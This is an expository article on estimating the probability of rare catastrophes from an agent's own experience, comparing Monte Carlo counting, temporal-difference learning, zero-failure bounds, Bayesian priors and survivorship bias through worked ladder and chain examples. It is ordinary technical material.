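# Estimating the probability of rare catastrophes from an agent's own experience

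## The problem and the quantities to be estimated

Estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe from an agent's own experience is a statistical problem shared by reinforcement learning and rare-event simulation. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents, which are systems such as robots or driving programs that repeatedly observe their situation and act. One of its standard tasks is to predict how an agent will fare if it keeps behaving as it does now. Rare-event simulation, a branch of applied probability, deals with events too infrequent for their probability to be estimated easily by counting. Its usual applications include queueing systems, communication networks, finance and insurance, and a newer one is testing autonomous vehicles and assistive robots before deployment (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency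 Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*).

The probability of disaster is hard to estimate because a competent agent seldom enters unsafe states, so its record contains little information about how often those states lead to disaster. A careful driver who drives more mostly adds records of careful driving. The reliability of an estimate from such a record depends on the method, but the two fields have compared methods less than one might expect. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, knew of no earlier analysis of rare-event prediction in the reinforcement-learning literature, although Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) had studied a closely related problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*.

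### States, policies and episodes

A state describes the agent's situation at one time step. For a car, it might include the position and speed of every vehicle nearby. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, which here is either catastrophic or safe. On-policy data are records of episodes in which the agent followed the policy being evaluated in its ordinary environment.

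Once the policy is fixed, the agent's choice of action and the environment's response together determine the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. If the probability of each next state depends only on the present state, the sequence of states is a Markov chain. Whether this holds depends partly on what the state description includes. For example, if the description of a car's state omits the condition of its brakes, two situations with the same description can carry different risks.

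### The catastrophe probability as a value function

The catastrophe probability u(s) is the chance, starting from state s under a fixed policy, of reaching a catastrophic state before the episode ends safely. Existing reinforcement learning methods can estimate u because it is a special case of a value function, the expected total reward from a given state onward. Here the reward is 1 on entering a catastrophic state and 0 on every other step. The episode stops at the catastrophe, so the total reward is 1 if a catastrophe occurs and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is u(s).

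Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) set up the problem this way in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*. Cheng and Weare use a more general form, in which reward accumulates until the process leaves some set of states. In their example of a self-driving car, the set contains every state in which the car has not crashed. A reward of 1 per step gives the expected time until the crash. A reward of 1 at one particular exit gives the probability of leaving by that exit. This is the catastrophe probability, which they call the committor.

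Splitting the future into the next step and everything after it gives the Bellman equation:

u(s) = Σ P(s, s′) u(s′), summed over all possible next states s′,

with u = 1 at catastrophic states and u = 0 at safe endings. In words, the risk now is the average of the risks one step later, weighted by how likely each next state is.

Both boundary values are necessary. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) work with the counterpart of u, the probability of reaching a safe target before any failure, and assume that every run eventually reaches either the target or a failure. Under that assumption, the two probabilities add up to 1 and the equation has a single solution. Without it, the agent might stay forever in a closed region, never reaching a state with a fixed value, and any constant would satisfy the equation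 there. When they left out the safe ending and trained a network on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with failure as the only fixed value, the network classified every state as unsafe. This is unsurprising, because certain failure from every state solves the equation they used.

Many reinforcement-learning methods discount reward, multiplying it by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a certain catastrophe 100 steps away has a value of about 0.37. This value is not the probability of catastrophe, so comparing it with an observed failure rate is a mistake. It can still serve as a warning signal, and it is useful when a task never ends and some risk remains at every step. In that case the undiscounted probability of eventual failure may be 1 from almost every state, which doesn't help an engineer distinguish safer states from more dangerous ones.

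### The ladder example

In a small example model, the states run from 0 to 5, and state 5 is the catastrophe. Every episode starts at 0. At each step the agent moves up one state with probability 0.1; otherwise the episode ends safely.

From state s, the Bellman equation has two terms, 0.1 × u(s + 1) for the step up and 0.9 × 0 for the safe ending. Since u(5) = 1, u(4) = 0.1, u(3) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and so on down to u(0) = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The agent also visits state s + 1 one tenth as often as state s.

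| State | Catastrophe probability u(s) | Expected visits in 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5 (catastrophe) | 1 | 1 |

About 90,000 of the 100,000 episodes end at the first step. The agent reaches the highest-risk state about ten times and the catastrophe once on average, so a given sample may contain no catastrophes or three. Each step up has a probability of one in ten, so no single transition in the model is especially rare; only the run of five in a row is improbable. The ladder is simpler than real agents, which have many routes to disaster and states that nobody can list, but it is useful because the right answer is known.

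### What each method does with one run

The Monte Carlo estimate of u(s) is a plain fraction:

û(s) = (runs from s that ended in catastrophe) ÷ (runs from s),

where the hat marks an estimate, and a run that passes through s on its way elsewhere counts as a run from s. Temporal-difference (TD) learning works one step at a time. After a move from s to s′ it changes the estimate for s by

û(s) ← û(s) + α [target − û(s)].

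The target is 1 if s′ is catastrophic, 0 if s′ is a safe ending, and the current estimate û(s′) otherwise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target.

Suppose the agent climbs from 0 to 3 and the episode then ends safely. Monte Carlo waits for the ending and then counts one more safe outcome for states 0, 1, 2 and 3, so all four estimates fall, or stay at zero if they were already there. TD updates separately from each of the four transitions. If its estimates were correct beforehand and α is 0.1, the move from 0 to 1 raises û(0) from 0.00001 to 0.000019, the later moves raise û(1) and û(2) by the same proportion, and only û(3) falls, from 0.01 to 0.009. This near miss therefore lowers Monte Carlo's estimate of the risk at the start and raises TD's, though over many runs these movements average out. If all the estimates were zero, the same run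 would leave TD's at zero too, because they can't rise until the data include a transition into catastrophe.

Batch TD removes the dependence on the learning rate. It estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency in a stored data set, then solves the Bellman equation using these estimates. The general version is called least-squares TD.

### Judging an estimate of a tiny number

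The bias of a method is the difference between the average of its estimates, over many repetitions with a fresh data set each time, and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so neither is enough alone to judge a method. For example, a method that always answers "zero" has no variance, but it is wrong whenever the true probability is above zero.

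The error in an estimate of a small probability is most informative when compared with the true probability. Relative error is the estimate's typical error divided by the true probability. Bai and colleagues aim for an estimate that falls, with high confidence, within a chosen fraction of the true value. By this standard, an estimate of zero is a substantial error even when the absolute difference is tiny.

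When the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.00001 per episode, the smallest considered here, a guaranteed absolute error of 0.001 is too large to be useful, though it would be excellent in many branches of statistics. It allows any estimate from zero to 0.00101. Over a million episodes, the expected number of catastrophes is 10, but the estimate could imply anything from 0 to 1,010. Always estimating zero, which requires no data, gives an error of only 0.00001, a hundred times smaller than the guarantee.

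To check their learned values, Fontanari and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations from each of 1,000 states per system and tested whether the probability of success was above or below 0.99. They chose that threshold partly because a stricter one would have needed substantially more runs. It suits a controller that must decide when to hand over to a backup, but a state with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with 1 in 100,000 would normally both pass. The difference is very important to anyone who plans to deploy the system a million times, because they would expect about 1,000 failures at the first rate and about 10 at the second.

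### Where the rarity comes from

Two agents can have the same probability of catastrophe but pose different estimation problems. Suppose a cautious agent enters a dangerous state in 1 episode out of 10,000, and 1 in 10 of those episodes ends in catastrophe. A bolder agent enters a dangerous state in 1 episode out of 10, but recovers so well that only 1 in 10,000 of those episodes ends in catastrophe. Both have a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode. A log of 100,000 episodes would contain roughly one catastrophe for either agent, but about 10 visits to a dangerous state for the cautious agent and about 10,000 for the bolder one.

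The two agents also call for different estimation methods. If an engineer could start 1,000 episodes directly in the dangerous state, the cautious agent would produce about 100 catastrophes, plenty for estimating the second factor in its risk. The bold agent would produce 0.1 on average, because it rarely fails even after entering the dangerous state. Restarting it there does little unless the engineer can also find intermediate stages on the way to failure, or make failure more likely and correct the estimate for that change.

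Some rare events happen whatever action the agent has just chosen. Frank and colleagues give the examples of a network link that fails and a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. In their model, the rare event occurs at each step with a small probability, which may differ from state to state, and the next state is then drawn from a distribution g that does not depend on the agent's action. Otherwise the next state is drawn from f, which describes normal operation and does depend on the action. They count an event as "rare" only if it also has a large effect on the value function, since an infrequent event with little effect needs no special treatment. In such a problem, a riskier policy does not make the event more frequent, and the states just before it may look ordinary.

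### What the evaluator is free to do

The methods also differ in what they require of the person doing the estimating. Often that person has only a log of on-policy data, and will get no more data or will get it only at the natural rate. Monte Carlo and TD can both work from a log, but neither can make up for poor coverage, which is the extent to which the data include the states and routes through which catastrophes happen. If the ladder had a second route to state 5 that no recorded run had taken, it could not be detected from the log.

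Sometimes the evaluator can make the agent take dangerous actions more often than its own policy would, then reweight the results to estimate the risk under the original policy. This helps when accidents are rare because the agent is cautious. It doesn't change the frequency of events the agent can't control, such as gusts of wind, and outside a simulator it makes a real accident more likely.

A simulator gives the evaluator the most freedom, but simulators differ in what they allow. If a simulator can save a state and restart from it, the evaluator can run many continuations of the same near miss, which splitting methods require. The Hopper evaluation also relied on restarts for its 4,000 runs per state, although the learning method itself needs only sampled transitions. Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution and corrects for the alteration, so the evaluator must be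 able to change some of the probabilities and must know their original values. Frank and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows the true rate of the rare event and can change it in simulation, but cannot modify f or g. Xu and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the evaluator knows the true distribution of disturbances, such as sensor noise or the behaviour of surrounding vehicles, and can adjust the disturbances at every step. The evaluator need not know how the simulator computes the next state from a state, an action and a disturbance. All of these methods estimate the probability of catastrophe in the simulator, and more runs will not reveal an error in the simulator itself, such as gusts that are half as frequent as real ones.

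## What counting failures can show

The error of a Monte Carlo estimate follows exactly from the binomial distribution, provided that the episodes are independent and each has the same probability p of catastrophe. In N such episodes the number of catastrophes has mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the count by N gives an estimate with mean p, so it is unbiased, and with variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing that variance by p² puts it on a relative scale:

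relative variance = (1 − p) / (Np).

The relative error is the square root of this. When p is small, it is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of catastrophes in the sample. Running more episodes therefore reduces the relative error only by raising the expected number of catastrophes.

A relative error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so N must be 100(1 − p)/p, enough episodes to expect about 100 catastrophes. On the ladder, where p is 1 in 100,000, that is about 10 million episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many. Because 10% is only the typical error, an evaluator who wants to estimate p to within 10% in 95% of attempts needs about 38 million episodes.

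Some general-purpose formulas make the task look far harder than this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded outcome, to explain why ordinary test sets work badly for rare and very harmful failures. On the ladder, the inequality requires about 1.5 trillion episodes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is at most 0.000001 too low. The problem itself requires only the 10 million episodes, and the inequality gives a much larger number because it ignores the small variance of a rare event.

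### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always wrong

With 10,000 episodes on the ladder, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 0.99999 to the power 10,000, or about 90%, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise there is at least one catastrophe, and the estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the true probability. The estimate is unbiased, because the many zeros and the few large overestimates average out to exactly 1 in 100,000, but no single sample of this size can give an estimate close to that.

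| Episodes | Expected catastrophes | Relative error | Chance of estimating zero | Smallest estimate above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% | 10 times the truth |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% | the truth |
| 300,000 | 3 | 58% | 5% | a third of the truth |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% | a tenth of the truth |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically none | a hundredth of the truth |

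At 100,000 episodes, the estimate is zero 37% of the time, exactly right another 37%, and at least double the truth in the remaining 26%. The usual error bar doesn't help here, because analysts compute it by substituting the estimate for p in the variance formula. When the count is zero, the computed error is also zero, so the samples with the least information appear to be the most precise.

With 100,000 episodes, the relative error from counting failures is close to 100% at every state from 0 to 4. The higher states carry more risk, but the agent visits them proportionally less often, so counting is no more accurate there.

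Uesato and colleagues say that ruling out a failure rate above ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. Even then, an agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of completing 1/ε episodes without failing. Their appendix overstates the chance of no failure in 2/p episodes, giving it as more than 50% when the limit formula printed beside it gives about 13.5%. Their practical point still holds. When they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid by counting falls, 36 had never fallen by the end of the evaluation, so the counts could not rank those 36.

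### An upper bound after no failures

A clean record does rule some things out. If the probability of catastrophe were p, the chance of n independent episodes without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three", and it gives a 95% upper confidence bound. The exact formula, as *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sets out, requires 29 clean trials to bound a failure rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. After 10,000 clean episodes on the ladder the bound is 0.0003, thirty times the true probability.

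The 95% bound means that if the failure rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, since that claim needs a prior. Nor is the bound a maximum, although Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) equated it with the "maximum risk" when they recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. An agent with a risk of 0.0005 per episode, which is above the bound for 10,000 episodes, would still complete that many without a failure about 0.7% of the time.

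The bound depends only on n, so it does not estimate the risk either. An agent that can never fail and the ladder agent both get 0.0003 after 10,000 clean episodes. Treating the bound as an estimate can exaggerate the risk. In drug regulation, official guidance applies the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make some of them look more common than they are. Combining bounds makes the exaggeration worse, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about comparisons between treatments. If an agent has 1,000 clean episodes in each of ten equally common environments, averaging the ten bounds gives 0.003, whereas pooling the episodes first gives 0.0003.

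The bound is demanding as a pass mark. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes without a failure. An agent whose risk is exactly 1 in 100,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent would need a risk nearly 60 times lower.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far the results of tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models should shift belief between a given harm rate and half that rate. Applied to the ladder, the method compares risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would, after 10,000 clean episodes, still give the higher risk a probability of about 49%. If those episodes had included one catastrophe, the figure would be 66%. For common harms, by contrast, a clean record can be stronger evidence than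 a single failure, because a failure was expected.

### How far the prior decides the answer

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability distribution for the risk, at the price of needing one to start from. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters a and b act like an earlier record of a catastrophes in a + b episodes. After n clean episodes, the mean of the updated distribution is a/(a + b + n). Three priors give these results after 10,000 clean episodes:

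| Prior | Mean risk | 95% chance that the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 0.00005 | 0.00019 |
| Informative (a = 0.1, a + b = 10,000) | 0.000005 | 0.000029 |

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard ways of expressing ignorance, yet on the same data their posterior means differ by a factor of two. The informative prior represents an assessor who expects a risk of about 1 in 100,000, based on experience with similar agents. Its posterior mean is one-twentieth of the uniform prior's.

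Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in a medical example. None of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give before a scan. The rule of three and the uniform prior both put the 95% upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. A prior based on the old contrast agent's known risk of 0.15% put the limit at 0.11%. Winkler and his colleagues argue that supposedly neutral priors are unrealistic in such cases, since a symmetric prior gives even odds that more than half of all patients will react. That seems right, and the argument is stronger for an agent whose designers expect it to be safe.

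They also warn that a cautious input can produce an incautious conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Estimating the unknown false-positive rate with the rule of three gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their own estimate, from a prior informed by experts, gave 5.3%. The rule's "conservative" false-positive rate was higher, so it made a real illness look less likely.

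### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers in software reliability have tried to keep the benefit of prior knowledge without inventing a full distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, and then searches all the priors consistent with them for the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao and colleagues work with a partial belief of this kind: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, based on evidence such as design checks and simulation. The claim to be tested is that the rate is below a looser limit p. After n clean runs the worst prior places all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p, so that the confidence is

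θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the agent has completed 10,000 episodes without failure. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the agent met the goal can now be at least 96% confident that it meets the limit. That figure falls to 71% for an assessor who was 50% sure, and to 21% for one who was 10% sure. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence in the same limit would require 30,000 episodes without failure. Strong evidence from design can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but the formula can't be used to judge whether the 90% was justified.

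The worst prior also changes with the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many clean uses would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 uses without failure. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 are enough. When they keep only the probabilities that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and take the worst prior consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861. This worst prior puts nearly all its weight on a rate of about 2.4 in 10,000 or below, which is low enough to make a long clean record believable but high enough to leave a risk of failure in the next 46 uses. For horizons of 500 and 1,000 uses, they chose confidence levels that the uniform prior again meets with 4,602 clean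 uses, but the conservative requirement rises to 49,322 and 51,882 respectively.

All these calculations assume independent runs, but a thousand drives along the same empty road provide far less evidence than a thousand independent drives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and shows that when the prior evidence is weak, further failure-free runs can eventually lower, rather than raise, the conservative confidence in a bound. The conclusions also depend on how detailed the log is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records failures without their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

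### When outcomes decide which data exist

A catastrophe can also destroy the evidence that it happened. Suppose a company sends out 1,000 robots for 100,000 episodes each, every robot has the ladder's risk, and a catastrophe destroys both the robot and its log. About 368 robots come back, with logs of some 37 million episodes and no catastrophes. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 8 in 100 million, more than 100 times below the true risk. Collecting more logs from survivors would push the bound even further below the true risk. If the robots had instead sent back their records as they worked, the company would have records of about 632 catastrophes in 63 million episodes, which matches the true risk of 1 in 100,000.

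An agent that relies on its own memory can't make this repair, and neither can a civilisation. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that the Earth's long survival doesn't prove that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They instead used the distribution of planets' ages and the Earth's relatively late formation, which avoid this selection effect, to obtain an upper limit of one such catastrophe per billion years from causes outside human control.

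Catastrophes that some observers survive distort the record less than those that no one survives. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model and an "overconfidence parameter" to measure the distortion. If a catastrophe has a probability of 50% and observers survive it one time in ten, then only 1 in 11 histories with surviving observers contains the catastrophe. A survivor who estimates the risk from the record will get about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

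Avoidance pushes estimates the other way. An agent that avoids a state after a bad experience gathers no more data there, so it never corrects its high estimate of the risk, while an agent with a lucky start keeps returning and improves its estimate. Suppose a state has a 1% chance per visit of a failure that the agent survives. The agent visits ten times, gives up if it has failed at least once, and otherwise continues to 1,000 visits. Nearly one agent in ten gives up, with an estimate of at least 10%. Averaged over all agents, the estimated risk is 1.9%, almost double the true risk.

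This is the "hot stove effect". Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that it doesn't require complete avoidance. In one of his examples, the learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero. Whenever a better early average leads to a larger later sample, the expected final average is too low, whatever the distribution of payoffs. Bayesian updating removes the bias on average across learners, but when payoffs are normally distributed, most learners still end up too pessimistic.

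The same thing can happen to a test team whose agent never changes its behaviour. If the team runs the ladder until the first catastrophe and reports one divided by the number of episodes, its estimate will be 11.5 times too high on average, mostly because of the few tests that end early. Choosing the number of episodes in advance removes this bias but does not reduce the binomial error.

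## What temporal-difference learning adds in theory

A Monte Carlo estimate for a state uses only the runs that passed through that state. Temporal-difference learning can also use runs that never visited it but reached some of the states that follow it. Pooling runs this way can greatly reduce the error, but it does not improve an estimate of the overall failure rate from an agent's own log.

### Pooling runs that meet

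In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) explain the advantage with the example of an online shop testing 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random. A few click through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo estimates a version's sales rate as the fraction of its own visitors who bought. Batch TD multiplies the share of that version's visitors who clicked by the share of all checkout visitors, from any version, who bought. If the versions are about equally good at attracting clicks, the second share is estimated from about 100 times as much data as any one version supplies.

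If 1 visitor in 10 clicks and 1 in 10 of those buys, TD's average squared error is a tenth of Monte Carlo's. Most of the remaining error is in the click rate, which can be estimated only from that version's own visitors. If 1 visitor in 1,000 clicked but 9 in 10 of those bought, TD's squared error would be about 90% of Monte Carlo's, because nearly all the uncertainty would come before the runs merge. TD therefore helps most when the hard-to-estimate part of the risk comes after runs from different places have merged.

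Cheikhi and Russo turn this into an exact measure. For two states s and s′, let C(s, s′) be the expected number of visits to s′ that follow a visit to s, divided by the expected number of all visits to s′. The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient C(s) is a weighted average of C(s, s′) over the states s′. The weight of s′ is proportional to the expected number of visits to s′ from s, multiplied by the variance that one step from s′ adds to the outcome. For a catastrophe probability, this is the variance of u at the next state. Their theorem, for independent episodes in a Markov chain with finitely many states, is that as the number of episodes grows,

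(mean squared error of batch TD at s) ÷ (mean squared error of Monte Carlo at s) → C(s).

The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, so in the limit batch TD is never worse than Monte Carlo. In one of their simulations, with five states at each stage and a horizon of 120 steps, TD's squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. In another, TD's advantage shrank when runs from different starting states met later, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

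TD's advantage is larger when estimating the difference in value between two states, where its squared error was up to 100 times smaller in the first simulation. If both states lead to a common third state, any error in the third state's estimated value affects both estimates and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An agent using TD may therefore learn which of two actions is riskier well before it has a good estimate of either risk.

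### Why an ordinary log gains nothing overall

If every episode starts in the same state s₀, every visit to any other state follows a visit to s₀. Each C(s₀, s′) is then 1, and so is their average, C(s₀). Batch TD therefore has no asymptotic advantage for s₀, even if the episodes later pass through many of the same states.

On the ladder the two estimates are equal at any sample size. Let n₀ be the number of episodes, n₁ the number that reached state 1, and so on up to n₅, the number of catastrophes. Batch TD estimates each step's probability by its observed frequency and multiplies the results:

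û(0) = (n₁/n₀) × (n₂/n₁) × (n₃/n₂) × (n₄/n₃) × (n₅/n₄) = n₅/n₀.

Everything cancels except the number of failures and the number of episodes. With 100,000 episodes, the relative error is close to 100%, as it was for counting.

The same cancellation happens in any finite table estimated from complete episodes. Write N(s) for the number of recorded visits to s and n(s) for the number of episodes that started there. Multiply the estimated Bellman equation at each state by N(s) and add the results over all states. Every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or an arrival from another visit, so the terms for arrivals cancel and leave

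Σ n(s) û(s) = number of recorded catastrophes.

The TD estimate, averaged over the recorded starts, exactly equals the recorded failure rate. So TD cannot improve the estimate of the overall failure rate per episode, which is usually the number that someone deploying the agent wants. It can still improve the estimates for individual states, such as two kinds of near miss that lead to the same skid.

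### Starting on every rung

The result changes when the evaluator can choose where runs begin. Suppose the evaluator runs 20,000 single-step trials from each of the five rungs, states 0 to 4. Each estimated step probability then has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 20,000) = 0.00045. The five estimates are independent, so their product has a relative variance of 1.00045⁵ − 1, or about 0.00225, and a relative error of 4.7%.

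| Data | Steps observed | Expected catastrophes | Relative error of û(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 episodes from state 0 | about 111,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 20,000 one-step trials from each rung | 100,000 | 2,000 | 4.7% |
| 44.4 million episodes from state 0 | about 49 million | 444 | 4.7% |

With slightly fewer steps than the first data set, the restarts give the precision of 44 million ordinary episodes. This precision requires both the restarts and TD. If the evaluator instead ran each of the 100,000 trials to the end of its episode, Monte Carlo would still have only 20,000 runs from state 0, with an expected 0.2 catastrophes among them. Cheikhi and Russo's coefficient for state 0, which is a weighted average, would be about 0.0004, because state 4 carries 90% of the weight and only about 1 in 11,000 visits to state 4 would come from runs that started in state 0.

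The gain grows as the ladder gets longer. With ten rungs, catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, and 10,000 one-step trials on each rung would estimate it with a relative error of 9.5%. Collecting these data requires a simulator that can be restarted from each rung, and splitting can create the starting points during the run.

### A long chain of ordinary steps

Cheng and Weare showed that a gain of this kind occurs in a much wider class of problems than the ladder. Their main example is a chain of n states in a row, which at each step moves to a neighbouring state or stays put. In the long run, the chain spends most of its time near the two ends and the middle, and seldom crosses the two stretches between them. The rare event is reaching state n before state 1. As n grows, the three peaks of the long-run distribution become sharper and the crossings rarer. But however large n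 is, the chance of moving from any state between the ends to a given neighbour is at least about 0.13, so the rare event, as on the ladder, is made up of steps that are not themselves rare.

From state 2, next to the safe end, the probability of reaching the far end first is about 1 in 120 for 20 states, 1 in 4,200 for 40 and 1 in 3.6 million for 80. For a chain of n states, Cheng and Weare gave batch TD 10n³ independent one-step transitions (5.12 million for the longest chain), with starting points spread evenly over the interior states. They repeated each experiment 30,000 times. Batch TD's relative squared error, multiplied by the number of transitions, grew more slowly than n³, while Monte Carlo's relative squared error grew exponentially. At 80 states, about 65,600 transitions began in state 2. The same number of complete runs from state 2 would have less than a 2% chance of including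 one that reached the far end first.

The result is surprising because the standard theory of linear equations predicts little advantage. Under that theory, small errors in the transition probabilities can grow in the solution by a factor as large as the mean time to an ending. But the theory assumes the worst possible pattern of errors, and errors in observed frequencies do not follow that pattern, because the estimate of a small transition probability also has a small absolute error.

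### Why the bound is n cubed

Cheng and Weare first prove a central limit theorem. With M transitions, √M times the error of the TD estimate approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. For a catastrophe probability and one-step data, its variance at state i is

σ²(i) = Σ v(i, k)² × w(k) / μ(k), summed over all states k that are not endings.

Here v(i, k) is the expected number of visits to k in a run from i, w(k) is the variance of u one step after k, and μ(k) is the share of the data that starts in k. For the ladder with equal restarts, the formula gives five equal terms and the same 4.7%. It also shows the effect of poor coverage, since a state that matters to the risk but has a tiny share of the data contributes a very large term.

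They then bound the relative variance σ²(i)/u(i)² by adding, over all pairs of different states k and ℓ, the quantity

P(k, ℓ) / [μ(k) Q(k, ℓ)²].

Q(k, ℓ) is the probability that a run from k reaches ℓ before it returns to k or ends elsewhere. If Q is large, the risk at ℓ can't be much greater than the risk at k, because a run from k has a good chance of getting to ℓ anyway. An error in the estimated frequency of the direct jump then does little harm. Three assumptions keep the sum under control as n grows:

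1. Every non-ending state receives at least a fixed fraction α of an equal share of the starts, so that μ(k) ≥ α/n.
2. Transitions with a probability of at least some constant c are enough to connect every non-ending state to every other state.
3. If the shortest route between two states along those common transitions has d steps, the probability of jumping between them directly is at most a constant times exp(−βd²), for some positive constant β.

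By the second assumption, Q is at least c to the power d, since the run could follow the common route. Dividing by Q² multiplies a term by at most c to the power −2d, which grows exponentially in d. By the third assumption, P shrinks exponentially in d², which outweighs that growth for large d, so the ratio P/Q² is bounded by a constant. The first assumption contributes a factor of n, and there are at most about n² pairs of states, which together give n³.

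The ladder does not satisfy the second assumption, because nothing ever moves down, but the direct calculation shows that its relative variance grows only as the square of the number of rungs. The assumptions also exclude a more important case, a catastrophe that happens in one improbable jump, such as a sudden gust overturning a robot. The bold agent described earlier recovers from its dangerous state 9,999 times in 10,000. If the failure has no intermediate stages, TD cannot break its probability into a product of larger ones. An evaluator who starts every trial in that state would still need about a million trials for a relative error of 10%.

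The error also depends on the lag time, which is the length of each recorded piece of a run. Cheng and Weare made the chain five times less likely to move, so that most single steps recorded no change. With 40 states, the error was lowest at a lag of about 30 steps. At longer lags it rose towards the Monte Carlo error, because a piece long enough to reach an ending every time is a complete run.

### When the agent chooses the starting points

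All of these results come from evenly spread starting points, which an agent's ordinary experience doesn't provide. Cheng and Weare repeated the experiment with starting points drawn from the chain's long-run distribution, restricted to the interior states, to approximate cutting one long record into short pieces. The relative error then grew exponentially with n. At 80 states, the method usually gave no estimate because the estimated equations had no unique solution.

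If 5.12 million starts are spread evenly over the 78 interior states, each state gets about 65,600. If the starts are drawn from the long-run distribution instead, the chain's formula gives an average of about 1.5 for the least-visited state in each of the two hard stretches, and only slightly more for several of its neighbours. There is then a high chance that at least one of these states gets no starts, and without data from that state, TD can't connect the common states to the rare event.

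This experiment is the most relevant one in the paper for an agent that rarely enters unsafe states. Its starts were independent, unlike those in a deployment log, and Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results from a single continuous record. But the cause of the failure would remain, because a competent agent's record is just as lopsided. Weare and Dinner (2026) reach a similar view in *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, a review of methods for simulating molecules, where the same probability describes a molecule's chance of reaching one stable form before another. They argue for good coverage of the transition region and call sampling from the long-run distribution statistically undesirable because it gives the transition states so little weight.

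### Learning from one transition at a time

Online TD, which updates its estimates after each transition and usually discards the data, moves towards the batch solution only gradually.

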